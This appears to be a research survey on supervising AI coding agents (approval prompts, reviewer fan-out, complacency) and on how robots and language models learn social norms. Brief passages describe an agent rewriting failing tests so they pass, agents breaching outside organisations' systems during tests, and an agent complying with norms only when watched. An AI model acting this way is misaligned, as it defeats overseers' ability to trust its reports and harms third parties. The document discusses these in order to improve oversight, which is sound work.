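| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Run commands and list them afterwards |
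| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the person | Run commands without reporting them or accepting a stop |

The model applies the scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, a company could let an agent read any file without asking but require approval before it deletes one. Parasuraman and colleagues also point out that automation changes what people do and doesn't simply replace them. A programmer who hands the coding to an agent becomes a reviewer.

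The scale describes what a system allows a person to do, which may differ from what the person does. If someone clicks "approve" without reading, their level 5 agent is in practice a level 7 agent, except that the records show a human decision behind every action.

### Complacency and the ironies of automation

Researchers call it complacency when people check an automated system too little because it usually works. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley treat overreliance that leads to such monitoring failures as a misuse of automation. They list workload and the automation's reliability and consistency among the factors that affect how well people monitor.

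In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a process can make the remaining human work harder. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible, then leaves operators with whatever was too difficult to automate. That usually includes noticing when the automation has failed and taking over.

Problems are hard to notice on a display where very little happens. Citing vigilance experiments from 1950, Bainbridge says even a highly motivated person cannot watch one effectively for more than about half an hour. She adds that operators will not monitor automation effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time, so blaming complacency on careless people would be too simple. Plants sometimes made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

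Approval prompts seem more like the log than the quiet display. A user who gets a prompt every few seconds has plenty to do, but can give the right answer nearly every time without reading the question. An alarm helps someone who is watching a screen where nothing happens, but more prompts would only give this user more practice at clicking without reading.

Taking over from an automated system is hard because skills fade without use, and operators usually have to take over when conditions are already abnormal. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on people who had learned by running them manually, and that later operators would lack those skills. Software companies may face the same problem, since many of today's reviewers learned to judge code by writing it. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

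Her most awkward point is that when people install a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, someone still has to use that same judgement to check the computer's decisions. She calls this "an impossible task" and thinks the person can at most judge whether the decisions look acceptable. Checking is more feasible for software, since a developer can run a program to see whether it works without retracing how the agent wrote it. In medicine or law, checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it.

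### How many agents one person can run

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the person stops attending to it. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to deal with it. (They call this interaction effort, because most of it is thinking.) The share of the person's time that one robot takes up is interaction time divided by the sum of the two. Fan-out is the inverse of that share:

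*fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1*

Suppose a coding agent works for 30 minutes and then waits while a person reviews it for 5 minutes. Each agent needs 5 minutes of the person's time in every 35, so one person can run seven agents, with six working while the seventh is reviewed. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* instead divides a robot's active time by its interaction time, which gives 30/5 = 6 here because the formula leaves out the agent under review.

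Now suppose that the agent gets faster and produces more code in the same 30 minutes, and that review time grows in proportion.

| Output of a 30-minute run | Review time | Fan-out | Output reviewed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 5 minutes | 7 | 12 units |
| 2 units | 10 minutes | 4 | 12 units |
| 3 units | 15 minutes | 3 | 12 units |
| 6 units | 30 minutes | 2 | 12 units |

The last column stays the same because the person is already reviewing all the time. A faster agent therefore reduces the number of agents one person can supervise, without increasing the amount of checked work. Longer runs don't increase it either. If an agent runs for an hour and needs a 10-minute review, the fan-out is seven again, and the person still reviews 12 units an hour. To get more code out, the person has to review faster or leave some of it unread.

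Even seven agents is an optimistic estimate. Olsen and Wood break interaction time into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what it was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. They expect the first two to take longer as the number of robots grows. If each additional agent in the example added a minute to every review, the person could keep up with only four. Bainbridge mentions that plant operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A reviewer who returns to half an hour of unfamiliar code may similarly need more than five minutes.

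Neglect time can also be misleading. Olsen and Wood first measured how long simulated robots could run alone, but people actually left them alone for less time than that. Users saw a robot heading for a dead end and redirected it early, or gave it short tasks because they didn't trust it with long ones. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates how long a robot can run alone from how long the person thinks it can. In that study, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out. Actual fan-out fell further below its potential as the gap between the robot's ability and the person's estimate of it widened.

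*Teams*, an online reference page on HRI, describes fan-out as an upper bound for independent, identical robots and "only a designer guideline". Coding agents are often not independent, because one may change a file that another relies on. The formula is still useful for agents because it shows which quantity sets the limit, but fan-out values measured on robots do not carry over.

### What users approve and interrupt

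Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) contains field data on Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often while the agent was working. They did so in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

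Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch for trouble. This interpretation may be partly right, and such a change would be a sensible response to Bainbridge's problem. But a new user who is asked about each action can refuse one without interrupting anything, so the change of settings may explain some of the increase in interruptions. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. Users also interrupted for reasons other than preventing harm. In 32% of cases they supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. To show that supervision worked, researchers would need to know how many harmful actions users let through.

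Long unsupervised runs were still rare at the time. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The 30-minute runs in the worked example are therefore at the extreme end of that data.

Anthropic also studied customers who build their own agents on its models. People were involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Claude made these classifications and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so both figures are probably too high. People were still less involved in the complex tasks, where there was more to check.

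Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approve 93% of permission prompts. The figure is second-hand. It suggests why people might stop reading the prompts, but it can't show on its own that they did, because a careful reader would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were fine. The software developer Simon Willison, writing in August 2026, argues that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour. He prefers Anthropic's automatic mode, in which software decides which actions may go ahead, but points out that it would not have prevented the action in 11% of the cases under discussion.

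To measure how much the number of prompts matters, researchers could randomly assign users to see many prompts or few, insert some requests that a careful reader would refuse, and count how many of those each group refused. They would have to keep the inserted requests rare. Bainbridge warns that people stop trusting a system if someone artificially raises its failure rate to keep them alert.

### Review as the bottleneck

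Coding agents also create work for people who never chose to use them, because a colleague normally reviews each pull request, a proposed change to shared code, before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. The number doubled in ten months, and by then the company had labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

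The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, which means the number of such pull requests grew roughly ninefold. The share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

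The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and handled most of the extra load by approving without comment. We would expect this from the worked example, since faster production does not speed up careful reading.

Reviewers seem to have had too much code to read, whether a person or AI wrote it. Complacency about AI explains the pattern less well, because when He and colleagues compared pull requests from the same author in the same month, those written by AI were about as likely as the others to get a human review and received slightly more comments. If workload is the problem, warning reviewers not to trust AI would do little, and hiring more reviewers or producing less code would help more.

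The company's code did not obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly. Automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or many of the earlier human reviews may have been unnecessary. But developers can only undo mistakes they have found, and He and colleagues acknowledge that this measure misses defects and incidents. The study was also not randomised and covered only one company, which had unlimited AI budgets and a public target.

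Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that had no traceable AI use, and the review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those that did. Weighting the analysis by contributor eliminated this gap, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. Among the heavily automated contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. The small average gap is therefore a poor guide to how people supervise many agents at once.

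*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests made by a person with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the code got these pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. When people worked without AI, core members got faster approval and less scrutiny. Contributors who owned little of the code may have used AI for simpler changes. Volume alone does not explain the difference, and the paper calls for research into which tasks each group takes on.

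### When nobody can watch the work

The people in Olsen and Wood's experiments could redirect a robot before it got stuck because they could see it moving towards the obstacle. A coding agent can run many commands in the time it takes a person to read one, and its user usually learns about them from a log or the agent's summary. If the agent has misunderstood the task, its summary may repeat the misunderstanding.

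Bainbridge describes a similar problem in industrial plants. An automatic controller can compensate for a developing fault so well that operators don't notice it until they can no longer control it, so she recommends that automatic systems fail obviously. A coding agent could hide a fault by rewriting a failing test until it passes, and the user would see only a list of passed tests. Supervisors therefore need some evidence from a source other than the agent, such as tests it cannot edit or a record of changed files kept by other software.

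A robot arm bolted to a factory floor can only hit things within its reach, even if its instructions are badly wrong, but software agents have no such physical boundary. In 2026, agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Robot safety research that assumes a fixed workspace therefore applies to agents only once someone builds an equivalent boundary in software.

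Agents do have the advantage that stopping them often causes little disruption. Bainbridge's simplest advice is to shut a process down automatically in such cases, which works for many coding tasks but not for an aircraft in the air. An agent can also stop itself to ask a question, which is different from refusing an order. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, though Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments.

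Many of an agent's actions are also reversible. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample, such as sending an email to a customer, could not be undone. If an agent asked permission only for those, its user would see about one request per 125 actions and might well read each one. This would apply the model of Parasuraman and colleagues as intended, with less automation where mistakes do more harm.

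The weak point is the software that decides when to ask the user. Bainbridge wondered who would notice if an alarm system stopped working, and a user who relies on rare prompts is unlikely to notice a missing one. Some harmful actions also look reversible but are not. For example, deleting a leaked password from a public page does not help if someone has already copied it. Denying the agent access to the password or the outside network is safer in those cases, because it does not depend on anyone reading a prompt.

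## Norms written into robots and norms absorbed from text

An agent that asks permission only for irreversible actions has to judge all other actions alone, and people may object even to actions that are easy to undo. For example, if an agent moves a colleague's files into tidier folders, the colleague may be annoyed even if the agent quickly moves them back. To predict such reactions, the agent needs some understanding of norms, the rules of conduct that most members of a community follow and expect one another to follow. Robot researchers have mostly tried to write norms down in a form that a machine can look up, whereas language models learn them from text, and their developers never write most of them down.

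### What counts as a norm

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to take or avoid a type of action in a given context. The instruction is a norm only if enough people in a community follow it and demand that others follow it. Queuing in a coffee shop is a norm because customers do it and demand it of each other. Putting milk in coffee is only a common preference, since people don't demand that others do the same.

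When a norm is changing, people may still demand compliance after many have stopped complying. The definition does not include punishment, because a community might follow a norm so reliably that it never has to punish anyone. To comply with a norm, someone must know that others follow and demand it, and act for that reason, so a robot that stays silent in a library because its speaker is broken is not complying with a norm of silence.

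Malle, Bello and Scheutz describe six properties of norms that a machine's record of them should capture:

- Norms can prescribe, prohibit or permit an action.
- They depend on context. When the researchers asked people which actions everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path call for, 95% of the norms were specific to the scene.
- Most members of the community comply and are aware that others do, though people's beliefs about this can be wrong.
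- Demand comes in degrees. "Frowned upon" is weaker than "forbidden", and "suggested" is weaker than "required".
- When every available action breaks some norm, the strength of demand helps decide which one to break.
- The norms for a context probably form a network, with widely shared ones at the centre and weaker ones at the edge.

They write a norm as D(A, C), a number that shows how strongly a community demands action A in context C. A value of 0 means the action is prohibited, 0.5 permitted and 1 prescribed. They treat the action and the context as a pair partly because standard logic counts "if C, then A" as true whenever C is false, so "if this is a library, shouting is required" would be true at a swimming pool.

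An interval around the number shows how uncertain it is. Malle, Bello and Scheutz mention a proposal to have this interval also represent prevalence, or how many people follow the norm. That would be simpler, but a wide interval could then mean either that many people ignore the norm or that the robot has little data about it. The robot should respond differently in each case, because more observation helps only when it lacks data.

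### Two norms in a library

Suppose a robot works in a library reading room, and a reader asks it where the newspapers are. Library users frown on speaking aloud (an invented value of 0.2) but expect staff to answer questions (0.7). The robot would break a norm by either answering aloud or staying silent.

Malle, Bello and Scheutz want a robot in this position to minimize the total penalty for its violations, with larger penalties for stronger norms. A simple measure of the penalty is the norm's distance from 0.5, the point at which the community is indifferent.

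| What the robot does | Norm it breaks | Value (interval) | Cost (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers aloud | Keep quiet | 0.2 (0.1–0.3) | 0.3 (0.2–0.4) |
| Says nothing | Answer questions | 0.7 (0.6–0.8) | 0.2 (0.1–0.3) |
| Shows a map on its screen | None | – | 0 |

Without a screen, the robot would do slightly better to stay silent. But the two ranges overlap, so it can't be confident that silence is the lesser offence, and it might reasonably ask a librarian. Showing the map avoids the conflict, but only if the robot's designers included that among its possible actions.

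If somebody collapses and a reader across the room, too far away to see the screen, calls out for the defibrillator, the demand for an answer might rise to 0.98, with an interval from 0.95 to 1. The penalty would now be at least 0.45 for saying nothing and at most 0.4 for speaking, so the robot should speak.

The calculation is easy once the robot has the numbers and knows that this is an emergency, but getting the numbers is harder. People largely agree on how to rank terms from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", but a robot can't work out from the ranking alone whether breaking two weak norms is worse than breaking one strong one.

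### Where a robot's norms could come from

According to Malle, Bello and Scheutz, people learn norms from instructions, from what others do, from the consequences of what they do, and from approval or disapproval. Instructions are the most direct evidence, but people seldom state norms aloud or put them on signs.

Behaviour is easier to find but harder to interpret. On a hot beach, many people eat ice cream and many queue for it, but only the queuing follows a norm. Prohibitions are even harder to observe, because when everyone obeys one, there is usually no visible behaviour to record.

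An action's consequences help to show whether people do it because of a norm or because they want to. Queuing takes time that people would rather spend eating, so they probably do it because of a norm. An action that benefits others, such as holding a door open, also suggests a norm. Disapproval is clearer evidence of a prohibition, and stronger disapproval indicates a stronger prohibition, but somebody has to break the norm first. Approval reveals much less, because people don't get praised for following norms such as standing in line.

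The learning methods available in 2019 used only part of this evidence. One of them, inverse reinforcement learning, infers what people value from what they do and how others reward or punish them. A robot that watched a classroom this way might conclude that the teacher was breaking the students' rules. A robot that learned from approval by trial and error would have to be rude to real people to find out what they consider rude. Most of these methods also taught a robot which action was best without recording any norms, so it could not recognise when two norms conflicted. Malle, Bello and Scheutz therefore recommend a hybrid, in which designers supply a first set of legal, moral and social norms and the robot then updates it.

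Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, turn this recommendation into a procedure. Researchers first collect norms from the community where the robot will work and store them in a Starting Norm Base, a table that gives each norm's strength for an action in a context. A program without a body uses the table to plan tasks, and people correct its plans. The researchers repeat this, later in virtual reality, before they deploy a physical robot in a hospital. In this version, strength runs from −1 to 1 (speaking in the library, for example, would score −0.6), and the table records prevalence separately.

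Two small studies tested ways of collecting the norms. In one, 80 people looked at pictures of places such as a library or a restaurant and had a minute to type what people are supposed to do there (prescriptions) or are not allowed to do there (prohibitions). The researchers took the ten most common answers of each kind for each of eight places. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 appeared for only one place, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions.

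In the other study, 100 people judged whether norms from these lists applied to a place shown in a picture. More than 90% accepted the prescriptions listed for that place, but about half also accepted prescriptions listed for other places. Norms are therefore less specific to one context than the first study suggests. People list the norms that come to mind quickly, so a robot that knew only those would lack many norms that the same people would endorse if asked.

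The corrections take place in what Malle and colleagues call a Norm-Learning Game. The program receives a task, such as taking medication to a patient, and proposes actions. A teacher from the community can point out that it has mistaken the context, left out a norm or given a norm the wrong strength. If the table contains only "be quiet in a patient's room", the program might plan to enter without a word. The teacher would then add that it must announce itself when delivering medication. Mistakes in the game do no harm, so teachers can also correct prohibited actions that the robot would rarely see in a well-run hospital.

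The same table lists efficiency as a mild prescription, so the robot can weigh saving time against being polite. The robot is penalized for breaking a norm but not rewarded for keeping one, because otherwise it could accumulate unlimited reward just for not hitting objects. Malle and colleagues had not yet tested the full system when they published the method, so these studies support how it gathers norms much better than how it uses them.

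### When the norm itself is wrong

D(A, C) does not require A to be good. In the American South of the early 1950s, many lunch counters refused to serve Black customers. White residents followed this rule and demanded that others follow it, so within their community it met both parts of the definition. A robot waiter that had learned the community's norms accurately would also have refused to serve Black customers, and a larger survey of white residents would only have narrowed the interval around the norm's value.

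Norms can also persist when few people want them. Students may drink heavily because each wrongly believes that the others approve, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. A survey about how people are supposed to behave at parties could record heavy drinking as a norm. A robot that acted on the survey and offered everyone another drink would make heavy drinking look even more popular.

A single value for a whole community can also hide disagreement. If 80% of visitors expect a handshake and 20% object to touching strangers, a reception robot that follows the majority will offend one visitor in five. A value of 0.5 could mean that nobody minds, or that half the community prescribes what the other half forbids.

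Robot researchers have partial answers to this objection. *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2015) treats a system of norms as only one part of moral competence, along with moral vocabulary, judgement, decision-making and communication. Malle and Scheutz say they are listing what ordinary people expect of one another, not settling what true moral competence is. Malle and colleagues hope the Norm-Learning Game will show teachers the biases and contradictions in their own norms and prompt them to discuss these.

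Such a discussion might have helped with the drinking, but it would have done little at a lunch counter where all the teachers supported segregation. Deciding which norms to reject requires an ethical argument, which the table can't provide, and someone with the authority to act on that argument. The table's advantage is that people who want to remove a bad norm can find it there.

### How a language model picks up norms

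A language model picks up norms as it learns to predict text. It predicts the next word of "his phone rang in the library, and everyone…" better if it gives "stared" a higher probability than "applauded". Training adjusts one large set of numbers to improve a vast number of such predictions. Afterwards the model can usually produce a correct answer about whether phone calls are acceptable in libraries, though nobody programmed in a rule about phones or libraries. Later training on instructions and people's preferences influences which norms its replies tend to follow.

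Text contains all four kinds of evidence at second hand. Explicit instructions are rare in everyday life but common in etiquette guides, house rules and advice columns. When people obey a prohibition there is little to observe, but people write complaints about those who break it. Text also includes arguments against bad norms, so a model can learn the case against segregation along with descriptions of it. But people rarely write about what everyone takes for granted, so the most ordinary norms could be among the hardest to learn from text.

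Before general-purpose models could do this well, researchers built datasets of norms to train them. Social Chemistry 101 (2020) paired situations from online forums with short moral rules, such as that it's okay to ask a partner to stop doing something that makes you uncomfortable. Developers used such datasets to train Delphi, the moral question-answering model that participants consulted as a robot or on a web page. Delphi tended to assume the most typical context. Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) point out in *NORMBANK* that it treated yelling as inappropriate, though people routinely yell on roller coasters.

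For NormBank, a dataset by Ziems and colleagues, annotators in the United States described when a behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected in a given place. For example, drinking coffee in a café is fine for a customer but not for a barista who is working. The dataset contains 155,000 norms, but when other people checked a sample, a majority judged only about half of the entries fully correct. Some of the disagreement came from different backgrounds. One annotator knew that Cambodians honour their ancestors at New Year, while another marked the custom as unexpected. Ziems and colleagues also used GPT-3 to suggest roles and behaviours, so some of the data from which other models would learn norms came from a language model.

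Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, gave general-purpose models written scenes from three studies of robots and compared the models' ratings with those of the original participants. In one study, participants rated whether a robot should apologise, explain itself, ask for help and so on in situations such as knocking a box off a table or driving between two people who were talking. GPT-4's ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with theirs. The correlation was 0.83 for ratings of how desirable, intentional and surprising a behaviour was.

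A rank correlation shows only that GPT-4 put the scenes in much the same order as people did. On a five-point scale, GPT-4 rated the options where the robot says what is happening and what it will do next 1.8 points higher than people did, so a robot that acted on those ratings would give more commentary than people wanted.

The remaining study asked whether people judge a behaviour differently when a robot rather than a human does it. GPT-4 mostly missed these differences, with correlations of 0.64 for intentionality, 0.20 for desirability and 0.03 for surprise, because it tended to give both the same score. People may also hold language models to different standards. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants judged ways of splitting money between two parties. They rated the same split most appropriate whether a person or a language model was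 deciding, but they rated eight of the 11 possible splits less appropriate when the model chose them. In the robot researchers' terms, the context includes who is acting, so a model that has learned what is appropriate for people has not necessarily learned what is appropriate for itself.

GPT-4 also did worse when given frames from the videos instead of written descriptions, with an average correlation of 0.57. It correctly described only half of the videos, and it missed that the robot had forced people to step out of its way. In 2019, Malle, Bello and Scheutz considered this kind of scene understanding out of reach for machines. GPT-4's result is a poor guide to the vision of current models, but it shows that a system can have learned a norm and still fail to detect that it applies.

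### Working out which mug someone means

People also use norms to work out what somebody means. Someone serving drinks who asks for "the mug" wants a clean one, while someone washing up probably wants a dirty one. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this called SNIC (Situated Norms in Context).

Abrams and colleagues wrote 120 short scenes, each with five to seven objects, an ambiguous request to a robot and one object that was the expected choice under a norm. The everyday norms included serving with clean dishes, not cleaning things that someone is using and dealing with hazards first. Two of the nine categories put priorities in conflict, for example by making the robot choose between a hazard and a dirty item. Each of 210 people read six scenes and ticked the object or objects that the speaker might mean. The researchers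 kept the 51 scenes in which the expected object got the most votes or tied for the most. They then used templates to expand these into 9,000 scenes, which they did not check with people.

They tested 12 models under three conditions.

| What the model received | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 | Average of all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the scene | 42.6% | 57.0% | about 44% |
| The description and a version in formal logic | 51.4% | 59.6% | about 44% |
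| Both of these and a list of the norms | 93.6% | 99.6% | about 71% |

Abrams and colleagues conclude that models have weak knowledge of implicit norms but can follow norms that someone lists for them. The scores support the claim about listed norms, at least for the two GPT models. They are weaker evidence for the claim about implicit norms, because people often did not single out the expected object either. Together, the published figures imply that half of people's responses to the 51 scenes named the expected object alone, about a third named it along with others, and a sixth left it out. For the scenes about whether to remove dirty items or books from a library floor, 31% of responses named it alone and 29% left it out.

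Abrams and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance-level agreement. It ranged from −0.11 to 0.22 across the nine categories. These values overstate the disagreement, because kappa can be low even when nearly everyone gives the same answer. In the category about items in use, kappa was −0.11 although 88% of responses included the expected object.

GPT-4.1's 57% is therefore not clearly worse than people would score. The figures are not directly comparable, since people could tick several objects and GPT-4.1 was scored on the expanded scenes. In 4,000 of those scenes the request was only "pick it up", which could refer to anything nearby. A model might have learned that people drink from clean mugs and still have failed to guess which object the researchers meant.

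The 99.6% also calls for some caution, because the list contained the norms the researchers had used to build the scenes, including which one should take priority in a conflict. GPT-4.1 had to find and apply the rule that fitted a scene, which is useful but much easier than working out an unstated rule.

The models were also fairly weak by current standards. Ten of the 12 were small, with 2 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and ran in a compressed form. GPT-4.1 was the strongest, and several generations of better models have appeared since, so the study is a poor guide to how often a current model would pick the wrong mug.

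### Better at American norms than at other people's

Newer models predict American norms very well. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. They asked 555 Americans to rate how appropriate a selection of these scenarios was, and asked models to predict the average ratings. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the averages than any participant's ratings were. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were each more accurate than 96% to 99% of participants.

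The comparison favours the models, because they were asked to predict the average while people gave their own ratings, so anyone who disagreed with the majority looked inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is partly an estimate of what the community thinks. That is reasonable, but the two tasks are still different. GPT-4.5 also made some odd mistakes. On a scale from 0 to 9, it gave waving to a friend in one's own room 3.0, while people gave it 7.7. People gave reading in church 6.4, perhaps because churchgoers read from Bibles and hymn books, but GPT-4.5 gave it 2.7.

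GPT-5 did much worse when the question was how norms differ between societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared estimates from GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. On average, the models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. Across societies, their estimates had an average correlation of only 0.23 to 0.33 with the survey.

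The models did best on kissing and flirting and poorly on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences that involve vulgarity. This fits the idea that models learn least about norms people rarely state, though the study did not test Eriksson and colleagues' explanation. Asking in the local language helped a little, but none of the four models reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where participants had answered the same Arabic questionnaire.

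Eriksson and colleagues can't tell whether the models lack the information or fail to use it when asked. Either way, the result for a designer is much the same. In the United States, a model's estimate may be nearly as good as a survey, but elsewhere it is still worth asking the community first, as the robot researchers do.

Models can also judge an action much as people do but misjudge how people will respond to it. In *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), most of the proprietary models rated the appropriateness of situations much as people did, but models in general overestimated how punitive people are and how ready they are to intervene after a violation. One reason may be that models learn from written complaints, while someone who merely sighs at a noisy neighbour leaves no text to learn from. An assistant with this bias might encourage a user to confront a colleague over something that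 most people would let pass.

### Looking norms up and asking a model

A table of norms covers only the combinations that somebody has entered, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly. The 555 scenarios in Strimling and colleagues' study combine only a behaviour and a place. Adding ten possible roles for the person acting and ten kinds of company would turn them into 55,500. A language model will give an answer for any of these, including those nobody has thought about. But it may be just as fluent about Algeria as about the United States, so gaps in its knowledge may be harder to notice than an empty cell in a table.

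A table is also easier to inspect. If the library robot shushes a reader who is calling for help, its designers can look up the values it used and correct them. A language model has no such entries for its norms. An assistant can explain which norms it considered and where they conflict, so the criticism that learning systems cannot express norms is out of date. However, the explanation is generated text and may not describe what produced the decision.

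When norms conflict, the table's priorities are explicit but depend on numbers that are hard to measure. A language model can generate options that no designer listed, such as whispering or passing a note, but its priorities are hard to know in advance. In SNIC, models that were good at choosing clean cooking tools tended to be bad at putting hazards before dirty items. With only 12 models, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that some prioritized cleanliness even when safety should have come first. Relying on a model's habits is therefore also risky when norms conflict and a machine has to decide whether to refuse an order.

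When a robot's norms are stored in a table, people can update them quickly once they notice that a norm has changed. In March 2020, a hospital that noticed people had stopped shaking hands because of COVID-19 could have lowered its robot's value for handshakes the same afternoon. A language model trained on older text would have learned from decades of writing that treated handshakes as friendly, and retraining it would have taken far longer. But its operator could have added a sentence about handshakes to its instructions as quickly as the hospital could update the table.

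Operators can therefore combine the two approaches by giving a model a short list of local norms in plain language. The list serves as the Starting Norm Base, and the model supplies the general knowledge of contexts that earlier robots lacked. The robot researchers' method of compiling the list carries over to assistants and agents almost unchanged, because they ask people what one is supposed to do in a situation and have others check the answers. The Norm-Learning Game should be easier to run with an office agent than with a robot nurse, because the agent can describe in text whom it would copy into an email or which folder it would open, and staff can correct the plan before it acts. Researchers would still have to test this with norms from real staff, since SNIC's designers wrote both the norms and the scenes.

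## Learning the unwritten rules of an unfamiliar group

An operator can add local norms to a model's instructions only if somebody has noticed them and written them down. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a new employee at a care home, who has to work out where to walk without disturbing residents, when the television channel can be changed and how residents line up for snacks. The employee learns by watching others and noticing who gets a disapproving look. An agent that joins an office team's chat and shared folders faces much the same problem.

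A model can't learn one care home's unwritten rules from text about other places, because the care home down the road may do the opposite. The rules may also change after the model's training ends. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reading the Room* that norms can emerge and shift within a single episode of repeated interaction. Many rules are also arbitrary, so an agent can't work them out by reasoning about what would be sensible. For example, a team that puts the project code at the start of every message could just as well have put it at the end.

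Researchers use "silly rule" to mean an arbitrary rule that a group enforces, such as a dress code or a greeting ritual. According to earlier work cited by Wynn and colleagues, silly rules help keep a group's whole system of norms stable. One plausible reason is that they come up more often than serious rules. For example, a newcomer to a village will find out within a day whether people mind a bare head, but may never see how they treat a thief.

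Silly rules are also useful in tests. A model could have learned from text that people drink from clean mugs, but if it obeys a rule that researchers have just invented, it must have learned the rule from the group. However, real local rules often have reasons. Residents may want the TV channel left alone because they are following a serial, and a model could use that reason to guess the rule. Tests with silly rules may therefore underestimate how well a model would do in a care home.

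### Whether a norm needs punishment

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, co-wrote both of these studies, which build on her account of norms. *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2026), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines normative competence as the ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviours and adjust future actions accordingly. A sanction is any response that penalises a behaviour, including mockery, criticism and exclusion.

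The theory starts from punishment and explains compliance as its result. If a group's members reliably punish the same behaviours, even selfish members will avoid those behaviours. The theory depends on third-party punishment, as when a customer who has already been served tells somebody off for pushing into the queue. This works only if people share a view of what counts as wrong. A court or legislature can supply that view, but in some groups people can learn it only by watching and asking.

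Malle, Bello and Scheutz, by contrast, leave sanctions out of their definition of a norm. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell also count it as evidence of a prohibition when people reliably avoid something that would benefit them. On their account, the expectation of punishment can sustain a norm even when nobody sees anyone punished.

The definitions differ more in what they require of a machine. An agent that complied only to avoid sanctions would meet Hadfield's definition, but it would have no reason to comply when it expected nobody to notice. Under the robot researchers' definition, the agent must follow the norm because others follow and demand it, and that reason still applies when nobody is watching. The difference matters for agents that work overnight and produce logs that few people read. But testing why an agent complied is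 much harder than counting its violations.

An agent that learns norms from sanctions can still learn bad ones, such as the segregation of lunch counters. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell's theory allows for institutions to change such rules, and they mention the legal change that required businesses to serve customers of all races. An agent that watched for sanctions might notice such a change sooner than one that relied on old text. But some customers would have kept disapproving of integrated service after the law changed, and the agent would have had to know whose disapproval to ignore.

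In *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) argues that static documents such as constitutions are insufficient for aligning AI, which should adapt as human norms change. This is a good argument for giving AI the ability to learn norms, but not for doing without fixed principles. An agent that took all its standards from the group around it would have no basis for objecting to what the group did.

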